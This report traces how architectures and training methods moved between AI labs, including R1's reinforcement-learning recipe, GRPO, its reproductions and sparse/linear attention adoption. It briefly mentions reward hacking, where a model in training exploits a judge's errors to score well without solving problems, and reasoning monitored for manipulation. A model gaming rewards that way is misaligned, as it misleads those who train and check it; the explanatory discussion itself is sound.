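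V3 and R1 came out so close together that the effects of the better model and the publicity cannot be separated by date. Liu's account suggests the model mattered more, since he says Moonshot kept the architecture because it had worked at scale and had beaten or tied with every alternative. The serving software also helped. In late February 2025, DeepSeek released its code for running MLA on Nvidia processors, along with an account of how it served V3 and R1. Liu writes that Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's way of dividing the model among processors, so it had copied the serving system as well as the network.

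Less is known about the closed American laboratories. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that V3 was a more important innovation than R1 and singled out its handling of the KV cache and its mixture of experts. He argued that V3's low cost was in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement. That same month, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was still digesting what DeepSeek had done and hoped to use some of its advances. The Information, citing unnamed employees, reported that Meta had set up several "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's models.

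None of these companies has said whether its closed models use MLA, or whether it already had something better. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses GQA, but OpenAI may have chosen a conventional design because anyone can inspect the model's weights. Amodei's comments show that at least one American laboratory had studied V3's cache design within five weeks of its release.

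## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1, 2024 to 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The advance came from a new training method and probably not from a new architecture. OpenAI has never described o1's architecture, but DeepSeek's response, R1, uses the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI withheld the training method, although it had published most of GPT-3's design, and Google and DeepSeek had published the designs of their mixture-of-experts models. This report includes o1 as a test of how much time a leader gains when rivals have to work out the method for themselves.

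### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credited the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and switch to another approach when one failed. It also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more computation, both during training and when answering each question.

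OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the rewards, the training problems or the size of the model. It also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it wanted to keep the reasoning unfiltered so that it could monitor it for signs of manipulation, but did not want to show unfiltered text to the public. It also cited "competitive advantage", since a rival could train its own model to imitate the reasoning. The announcement did include a few complete examples, which showed other developers what such reasoning looked like. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a public talk by three o1 researchers that October, also covered the model's learned habits.

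### The first responses

The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right with one answer per question. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. The scores come from the models' developers, except QwQ's, which DeepSeek measured. Google's scores are for the 21 January 2025 version of its model.

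| Model | Developer | Made public | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1, unfinished version | OpenAI | Scores only, 12 Sep 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 Nov 2024 | 52.5 | 91.6 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 Nov 2024 | 50.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 |
| o1, finished version | OpenAI | 5 Dec 2024 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
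| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 Dec 2024 | 73.3 | – | 74.2 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 Jan 2025 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 Jan 2025 | 77.5 | 96.2 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 78.2 |

DeepSeek released its preview model ten weeks after o1-preview. It beat o1-preview on both mathematics tests but scored 15 points lower on GPQA. Alibaba's QwQ followed eight days later with a similar pattern of scores. Alibaba reported a GPQA score of 65.2 for QwQ, almost 11 points higher than DeepSeek measured for the same model, so small differences between developers' figures mean little.

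Whether Kimi k1.5 matched o1 depends on which version of o1 it is compared with. Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* called it the first model from outside OpenAI to match the full version. But Moonshot's report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), compares it with the scores OpenAI published in September 2024. On AIME and MATH-500, Kimi beat those scores but fell slightly short of the ones published that December. It also scored lower than o1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 62.5 to o1's 67.2.

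*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with the December version of o1, using OpenAI's scores because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the o1 API from mainland China. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but scored lower on GPQA, short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0) and code editing (53.3 against 61.7). A later revision adds results for AIME 2025, an exam held in February, after R1's release. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average and o1 solved 12.0, so R1 had not simply memorised old exam questions.

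Anthropic took more than five months to follow o1 and still trailed it on AIME, but this is probably weak evidence of what Anthropic could have done. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Anthropic never competed for the top of these leaderboards because it was turning Claude into a programming agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, Anthropic reported 62.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 48.9 for o1.

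None of these models matched OpenAI's best model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, and reported a score of 96.7 per cent on AIME 2024. It did not release o3 until April 2025.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. It took V3's base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it with reinforcement learning alone, giving it no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

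In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program marked the mathematics answers by comparing the final result with the known one, and the programming answers by running the code on test cases. A correct mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The program gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers, but did not judge the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge because of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's errors and score well without solving the problem.

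An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) turned the marks into changes to the model. If G answers to the same question earn rewards r₁ to r_G, answer i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable.

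If three of the four answers are correct, each has an advantage of 0.58, while the wrong one has −1.73. A rare success or a rare failure therefore has the largest effect. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. The method needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time, which is why it needs a good base model.

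GRPO keeps changes to the model small in two ways. It compares the probability of an answer under the new and old versions of the model, and ignores further gains once the ratio of the two probabilities passes a set limit. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

PPO, the older standard algorithm, compares each answer's score with an estimate from a second neural network, usually about as large as the model itself. The second network takes a lot of memory and computation. Its estimate is also hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In DeepSeek's test on a small model, PPO came close to GRPO only after careful tuning.

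Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, although it was not rewarded for length. Late in training it used the word "wait" far more often, typically when it went back to check a step in its reasoning.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
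2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples. Some 600,000 were correct solutions generated by the model from the second stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

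The training stages that DeepSeek added for R1 raised the AIME score by only two points over R1-Zero's, so most of R1's ability in mathematics came from the simple method already used for R1-Zero. The added stages improved general usefulness far more. On ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to users' requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3.

The training was cheap for a developer that already had V3. DeepSeek puts it at 147,000 processor hours, about 5 per cent of the time V3 had taken, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier experiments, including those on a 30-billion-parameter model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, points out that DeepSeek also recorded two failed attempts. One used a model to score each step of the reasoning, and the other used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible next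 steps, as programs for chess and Go do. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, and a full account might have spared DeepSeek both attempts.

### How quickly others reproduced R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights with the paper, under a licence that allows almost any use, but did not release the training data or code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to recreate what was missing, and notes that DeepSeek also left out the settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

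The first small reproductions took less than a week. On 24 January a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero, a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to check its own work in a number puzzle. The group put the cost at under $30. A day later, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported 33.3 per cent on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 8,000 mathematics problems. Both groups used PPO, so GRPO was not essential. These projects confirmed that automatic marking could teach a small model to reason better, but neither model came near R1's scores.

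Matching DeepSeek's results at a given size took longer. DeepSeek had applied the R1-Zero method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and reached 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Researchers at ByteDance got only 30 per cent when they tried plain GRPO on the same model. In March, after several changes to the algorithm, they reached 50 per cent in half as many steps as DeepSeek. One change was to loosen the limit on how much more probable an answer could become. DeepSeek later disclosed in its revised paper that it had also used a very loose limit and that a tight one hurt performance. The original paper had left this setting out, which slowed others down, but ByteDance found a solution within two months.

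Training a model on R1's answers, known as distillation, was easier. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B this way on 800,000 samples, and several groups then did the same with their own data. Zhang and colleagues collected the results for 32-billion-parameter models.

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0 |
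| AM | 1,400,000 | 72.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

With only 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning, s1K-1.1 beat DeepSeek's result from reinforcement learning alone by almost ten points. The comparison is a little unfair because s1K-1.1 started with a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The result still suggests why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, since a rival would have needed very little of it.

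Some projects' scores may also be too high because their training data contained test questions. Only two of the groups that Zhang and colleagues surveyed had described proper checks for this, and one of them, the Light-R1 team, found MATH-500 problems in several of the public datasets.

None of these projects reproduced R1 itself. The reinforcement learning projects in the survey used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. They concentrated on mathematics and programming and mostly left out the general material that had made R1 a usable assistant. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project aimed to reproduce the whole process. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Open-R1's plan as distillation first, then R1-Zero's method, then the full sequence of stages. In the survey, Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter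 model scored 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5 per cent for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

In early March 2025, about six weeks after R1's release, Alibaba released the final version of QwQ-32B and reported a score of 79.5 per cent on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1's. Alibaba had also used reinforcement learning with automatic checks. But it had published a reasoning model before R1 came out, so the six weeks do not show how long it would have taken to match R1 starting from DeepSeek's paper.

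### Four months or eight and a half

R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues give 8.5 months for open models to catch up, because they count to R1-0528, an improved version that DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025. The table shows both counts, and what they would be if they started from the finished o1.

| Clock starts at | R1-Lite-Preview | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (12 Sep 2024) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
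| Finished o1 (5 Dec 2024) | – | 1.5 | 5.7 |

The shorter figure relies on tests that developers had chosen to report, mainly in mathematics and programming, where R1 was strongest. Cloutier and colleagues chose a set of benchmarks for the period and ran most of them themselves. They scaled each benchmark so that the best model scored 100, then averaged the results. R1 was 12.1 points behind on this average, and R1-0528 closed the gap with a score of 78. The set includes Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very obscure specialist questions. R1's weakness on factual questions suggests that this test would lower its score.

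They also considered only open models, so closed models from Google and Moonshot could not end the count. They acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks is partly a matter of taste. A different set could move the date by months.

Four months is the better estimate of how long the method stayed secret, though even that may be too long. DeepSeek had a working reasoning model by November and used an early version of R1 to prepare V3, which it released in December. For a customer who wanted an open model as good as o1 at most things, 8.5 months is a more realistic estimate of the wait.

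Both figures understate how long OpenAI had the method before its rivals. On the day of the announcement, it already had a version of o1 that scored 74.4 per cent on AIME. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a system called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems. If Q* was a forerunner of o1, OpenAI was at least a year ahead of R1, but OpenAI has not confirmed the connection.

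### Why secrecy gained OpenAI so little time

Rivals could have learned from o1's outputs, and soon after R1's release OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many such answers, but says it did not add them on purpose. That data ended in July 2024, two months before o1-preview, so the answers must have come from earlier models. R1-Zero learned only from scores on its own answers, and DeepSeek says R1's first examples came from R1-Zero. Outsiders cannot check this account because DeepSeek has not released the data. But the small reproductions show that the method works without o1's hidden reasoning, so R1 probably did not depend on copying.

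There is stronger evidence that rivals were already working on the problem. DeepSeek published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Its own preview followed o1-preview by ten weeks, which would have been very little time to produce it from nothing. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on computation at answer time by the middle of 2024. The general idea was older. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, linked o1 to a May 2022 paper which found that models do better when told to think step by step. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many laboratories.

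OpenAI's announcement was still valuable to other developers because its charts showed that using reinforcement learning to train a model's chain of thought worked, and that results kept improving with more computation. Moonshot's researchers cited OpenAI for the idea and wrote that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. OpenAI's results made it much less risky to commit people and processors to the approach, as GPT-3 had done for large models in 2020.

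Moonshot and DeepSeek published similar methods on the same day, so neither can have copied the other's paper. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot judged each answer against the average reward for its group, used no second network, and avoided tree search. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* notes that both companies also fine-tuned their models on long examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Both already had the researchers and a strong base model when OpenAI showed that the approach was worth pursuing. OpenAI's announcement and the companies' earlier work together explain their speed better than copying does, though the dates don't show how much each contributed.

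## Sparse and linear attention moving between laboratories, 2025 to 2026

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. Agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the results, can accumulate a million tokens of text. Both increase the computing resources attention needs, and in the autumn of 2025 two Chinese companies published ways to reduce them. DeepSeek's sparse attention reads only a selected part of the earlier text, while Moonshot AI's linear attention condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size state. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had a large model with DeepSeek's design five months later and a model that combined both designs by August 2026. Other designs from the same period had hardly spread by October 2026, and MiniMax, an early user of linear attention, gave it up.

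### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention chooses what to read

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) adds a small component called an indexer, which makes a rough comparison before the real attention step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the score of an earlier token s for the current token t as

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The indexer has a few heads of its own. It computes a query and a weight for each head from the current token, and a single key, shared by all the heads, from each earlier token. To score an earlier token, it takes the dot product of each head's query with that token's key, uses ReLU to set negative results to zero, multiplies each result by the head's weight, and adds them up. For example, if two heads have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a token with dot products of 2 and −1 scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. A token with dot products of 1 and 3 scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so it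 ranks higher. The model runs full attention on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and ignores the rest.

At DeepSeek's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, full attention covers only one in 64 of the earlier tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work for each new token grows with the length of the text. But each comparison takes little compute, because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

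DSA does not shrink the KV cache. Chen Zhang explains in *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (2026) that the model has to keep every earlier token because the indexer might choose any of them. However, sparse attention makes the cache easier to store. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes serving software that keeps only the selected tokens and the indexer's keys on the graphics processor and moves the rest of the cache to the host computer's memory.

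DeepSeek added DSA to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, in two steps. It first trained only the indexer, using 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where the existing attention put its weight. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. That is about 6 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek had used for V3, so a developer with a suitable model could adopt DSA without training a new one from scratch. DeepSeek built DSA on multi-head latent attention (MLA), its compressed-cache design, because V3.1-Terminus already used it. To keep the computation efficient, all of a token's query heads share each stored vector.

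DeepSeek released the result as V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts. In November, users of Chatbot Arena, who vote for the better of two anonymous answers, rated the old and new models about equally. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than the old model. DeepSeek had used the same post-training for both models, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. But V3.2-Exp had also trained on almost a trillion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss.

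### How Kimi Delta Attention updates its memory

In Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's design, each head keeps a matrix W of fixed size as its memory. Multiplying W by a key gives approximately the value that the layer has stored under that key. When a new token arrives with key k and value v, the layer updates W in three steps, shown here in a simplified form of the notation in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026):

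p = W D k
r = v − p
W′ = W D + β r kᵀ

D holds a decay factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, that is, each number in a key. Multiplying W by D fades the old contents. The layer then looks up the new key in the faded memory, which returns p, and subtracts p from the new value to get the error r. It corrects the memory by a fraction β of this error, then reads the corrected memory, W′, by multiplying it by the token's query.

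Suppose the memory returns 10 for a certain key, the decay factor is 0.9, the new value is 4 and β is 0.5. After decay, the memory returns 9, so the error is 4 − 9 = −5. The layer adds β times the error, or −2.5, and the memory now returns 6.5 for this key. The earliest forms of linear attention added new values to old ones without decay or correction, so they would have returned 14.

KDA refines Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Gated DeltaNet has the same correction step but fades a head's whole memory at one rate. KDA uses a separate rate for each channel, so a head can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly.

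*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design on 30 October 2025 with a 48-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. The model has three KDA layers for every layer of full attention with MLA, so three-quarters of its layers have no growing cache, and the total cache shrinks by up to 75 per cent. With a text of a million tokens, it can generate tokens up to six times as fast as a model that uses MLA throughout.

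Moonshot also compared the quality of several models trained identically on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, *Kimi Linear* gives scores of 51.0 for the KDA hybrid, 47.9 for a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 47.2 for MLA alone. In smaller experiments, Moonshot varied the mix of layers. The table shows each mix's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, on text the models had not seen.

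| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

A model with a small share of full attention outperformed one that used only full attention, but the advantage disappeared when that share was too small. Moonshot kept some full attention because linear attention's fixed-size memory cannot hold every detail of a long text. *Kimi Linear* identifies retrieval from long texts as the main weakness of purely linear models.

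The 1.4-trillion-token runs each used about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute for DeepSeek-V3. They were a careful test of the design but far too small to show that it works at scale.

### From one developer to the next

The table follows both designs. Most of the 2026 dates come from SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*.

| Released | Model | Developer | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
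| Sep 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek | DSA |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | KDA and full MLA, 3 to 1 |
| 11 Feb 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | DSA |
| 16 Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | DSA with a shared indexer |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | KDA and full MLA, about 3 to 1 |
| 26 Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu AI | KDA and DSA, about 3 to 1 |
| By Sep 2026 | Hy4-preview | Tencent | DSA with a shared indexer |

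Zhipu knew of DeepSeek's work, since *GLM-5* cites the V3.2 paper. Its previous flagship, GLM-4.7, used grouped-query attention (GQA), but Zhipu adopted both MLA and DSA for GLM-5. It took up DSA within five months of its release, though it had gone 14 months after V3 without using MLA in a flagship model. DSA may have made MLA worth adopting, because together they save memory and computation on long texts. Raschka also thinks Zhipu made the change to handle long contexts more efficiently.

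Zhipu then reduced the part of DSA's computation that still grew with the length of the text. From GLM-5.2 on, four layers share one indexer, so the model scores the earlier text a quarter as often. According to Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Tencent's 770-billion-parameter Hy4-preview reuses selections across layers in a similar way. Tencent's previous model, Hy3-preview, used GQA. Tencent adopted DSA at most a year after V3.2-Exp and the shared indexer at most three months after GLM-5.2, though it may have come up with the shared indexer independently.

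Moonshot took eight and a half months to go from Kimi Linear to Kimi K3, its first very large model with KDA. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. Of its 93 layers, 24 use full attention with MLA and the rest use KDA. K3 was the first convincing evidence that KDA works at this size. Moonshot released the weights by 27 July 2026, and Zhipu announced its own KDA model a month later.

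### GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with both designs

GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion per token. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, 34 of its 45 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and the other 11 use multi-head latent attention (MLA) with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). Kimi K3 still uses full attention in a quarter of its layers to look up exact details. Zhipu used sparse attention in the corresponding layers, so no layer in GLM-5.3-Flash uses full attention.

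On a text of a million tokens, the 34 KDA layers update their fixed-size memories at each token and never go back to earlier tokens. In the other 11 layers, the indexer searches the earlier text and full attention covers only the best matches. Even the search is slow at this length, so Zhipu merges every four of the indexer's keys into one weighted average, which leaves 250,000 keys to score.

Zhipu claims in its documentation that GLM-5.3-Flash needs 3.0 times less attention computation per head and per layer than GLM-5.3, and that its KV cache is 4.4 times smaller per layer on average. Flash also has fewer layers, 45 compared with 78 in GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 according to SemiAnalysis. The whole cache is therefore about 7.6 times smaller (4.4 × 78 / 45). Most of the cache saving per layer comes from Moonshot's design. If only 11 of the 45 layers keep a growing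 cache, that alone reduces the average by a factor of 4.1.

It is harder to tell whether this reduced the model's quality. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3-Flash's base model beats GLM-4.5's overall and is competitive with GLM-5's on most benchmarks. But GLM-5.3-Flash was also trained on a new corpus of 30 trillion tokens, which could have made up for a weaker form of attention.

A small cache was especially useful to Zhipu because it ran the model on Chinese chips, which it says are limited mainly by memory capacity and speed. A company with the newest Nvidia processors would have gained less from the same change.

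The model's settings suggest that Zhipu worked closely from Moonshot's design. Zhipu used nearly the same ratio of layers. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* notes that the sparse layers have no position encoding, so they do not mark where a token stands in the text. Moonshot had also left it out of the full-attention layers of Kimi Linear, relying on the KDA layers to encode token order.

A Moonshot researcher, Chen Guangyu, found another match the morning after the release. Each KDA decay factor is e raised to some power g, and both companies stop g from falling below −5. Since e⁻⁵ is 0.0067, each step preserves at least 0.67 per cent of a channel's old contents. Without such a limit, the product of many small factors can become too small for the 16-bit numbers used in training, and the calculation fails. Leiphone (雷峰网) reported Chen's finding in *像素级对标？* and argued that independent teams could arrive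 at −5 because the safe range is narrow. That is possible, but the article includes no experiments to support it. Moonshot had described the limit in its public report on K3, and another developer could have copied the number from there immediately.

Zhipu is very unlikely to have built the model in response to K3, because it was already testing the finished model anonymously about five weeks after K3 came out. By the usual rule, training on 30 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3, which occupied DeepSeek's cluster for almost two months. Zhipu had probably been working from the Kimi Linear paper and code, which Moonshot released ten months before GLM-5.3-Flash. Chen guessed that Zhipu added the limit of −5 partway through training, which would mean that it took the design from the small Kimi Linear demonstration and that one safety setting from K3.

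Zhipu calls GLM-5.3-Flash the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. The claim depends on the word "frontier", because MiniCPM-SALA had already combined them in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also released in August, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of Alibaba's own sparse attention. At least two large companies thus released models with the same general arrangement but different components in the same month.

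### MiniMax's two changes of course

MiniMax put linear attention into a large model well before Moonshot did. Li (李, 2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, tells the story largely from the recollections of Zhong Yiran, who led the design of the network. Zhong had studied linear attention since 2021 and tested it in models with up to 15 billion parameters. In late 2023 he was looking for a company willing to try it in a model of several hundred billion. He was almost certain it would work, but thought MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, saw the odds as about even. The project would take up more than 80 per cent of the company's research and development resources.

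A 15-billion-parameter model using only linear attention performed nearly as well as a standard transformer. But MiniMax found that linear attention in larger models was bad at retrieving specific details from long texts, so it added one layer of full attention after every seven layers of Lightning Attention, a simpler linear design than KDA. After about 3,700 training experiments, MiniMax began training the 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-01 in mid-2024. It released the model in January 2025 with a context of up to 4 million tokens.

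As MiniMax scaled up further, the hybrid also did worse than full attention at problems where a model has to connect several intermediate steps. MiniMax devised new tests and training methods, and in small experiments the hybrid caught up again. But the company still worried that its benchmarks, which had missed this problem, might miss the next one too. For M2, later in 2025, it went back to full attention, which cost more but was more predictable. Chen Zhang notes that MiniMax also reported a failure with sliding-window attention, a simple kind of sparse attention that reads only the most recent tokens.

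Agents then strengthened the case for sparse attention. An agent's context grows with every search result, error message and piece of code, and with full attention each further step takes more computation. In June 2026 MiniMax released M3 with its own design, MiniMax Sparse Attention, which selects the relevant parts of the text before applying attention. MiniMax says that with a context of a million tokens, M3 needs about a twentieth as much computation per token as its previous generation. The company kept sparse attention for M3.1 Flash in October, using it in all 60 layers.

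MiniMax-01 demonstrated linear attention in a very large model, but MiniMax later stopped using its method, Lightning Attention. Ant Group then put Lightning Attention into its trillion-parameter Ling 2.5 in February 2026. Other developers also adopted linear attention. Alibaba moved Gated DeltaNet from an experimental model into its main line, and Moonshot chose KDA for K3.

Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. An eighth of MiniMax-01's layers had full attention, against a quarter in Kimi Linear, and Moonshot's experiments with KDA found that seven linear layers to each full attention layer did slightly worse than three. KDA can also correct what it has stored, which Lightning Attention cannot. But perplexity and exam scores are the kind of evidence that had reassured MiniMax at first, and Moonshot's small tests could not rule out hidden weaknesses in KDA. K3 is much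 better evidence, though users would need time to find the kind of fault MiniMax feared.

MiniMax's history also makes a lag harder to measure. The company would have been classed as a leader in linear attention in early 2025. A year later, with plain GQA in M2.5, it would have been classed as a laggard, even though its engineers knew more about linear attention than most of those who were adopting it.

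### What Raschka's 101 models show

In September 2026, Raschka's gallery of model architectures had 101 entries, most of them open-weight models. He counted how many used each kind of attention, and a model can appear under more than one kind.

| Attention | Entries |
|---|---|
| GQA and close relatives | 65 |
| Mixtures of local and full attention | 27 |
| MLA and close relatives | 24 |
| Gated DeltaNet, Lightning Attention or KDA | 15 |
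| DSA | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4's compressed attention | 2 |

The counts overstate how dominant GQA still is and how rare DSA is. The gallery includes many models from before September 2025, which could not have used DSA, and very small models, such as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, which would benefit little from it. Some models in the GQA row, including MiniMax M3, also use sparse attention.

The entries are also not independent, because many come from the same developers. Of the six DSA models, one is DeepSeek's own, four belong to Zhipu's GLM-5 series, and one is Tencent's, so DSA has two outside adopters. Of the 24 MLA entries, five are DeepSeek's, including V3 and R1, which have the same network. Another six are Moonshot's and four are Zhipu's. Eight developers other than DeepSeek have used MLA, which is a better measure of its spread than the number of entries.

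### Designs that have hardly spread

DeepSeek replaced DSA in its models within seven months. DeepSeek-V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026, alternates layers of two new kinds of attention. Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one cache entry and then selects among the entries as DSA does. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, each compressed sparse layer stores 250,000 entries and each heavily compressed layer about 7,800. Chen Zhang reports that the larger version, V4-Pro, needs a cache 10 per cent the size of V3.2's at that length.

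Raschka's list shows this attention only in DeepSeek's two V4 models. SemiAnalysis' catalogue, whose newest entry dates from 23 October 2026, has no outside adopter either, though it covers only models the firm benchmarks. Software may be one obstacle to adoption. Programs that reuse stored text between requests are written for a uniform cache, but V4 keeps the latest tokens uncompressed until there are enough to merge, and its layers store different kinds of entry. DeepSeek therefore had to create a new cache layout for V4.

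Another part of V4, which DeepSeek calls manifold-constrained hyper-connections, has already spread. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running vector for each token. V4 keeps several of these vectors in parallel and learns how to mix them, with a constraint that stops the mixing from amplifying the signal out of control. Zhipu used this method, with four parallel vectors, in GLM-5.3-Flash four months after the V4 preview. The method works with any kind of attention and doesn't change the cache, which may help explain why it spread before V4's attention did.

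The newest case is Engram, a 196-billion-parameter memory in DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released on 10 September 2026. Engram stores vectors for short sequences of tokens, so the model can look up a common phrase instead of working out its meaning through many layers. No other developer in SemiAnalysis' catalogue has used Engram itself. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table with 51 billion parameters, but it came out in August, so it cannot be a response to V4.1 Flash.

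These unfinished cases make the average lag look shorter than it is. The next table counts calendar months from the first model with each design to the first one from another developer, or to October 2026 if no other developer had released one by then.

| Design | First model | First outside model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | V3.2-Exp, Sep 2025 | GLM-5, Feb 2026 | 5 |
| KDA | Kimi Linear, Oct 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash, Aug 2026 | 10 |
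| Constrained hyper-connections | V4, Apr 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash, Aug 2026 | 4 |
| V4's compressed attention | V4, Apr 2026 | None | Over 6 |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | M3, Jun 2026 | None | Over 4 |
| Alibaba's sparse attention | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Aug 2026 | None | Over 2 |
| Engram | V4.1 Flash, Sep 2026 | None | Over 1 |

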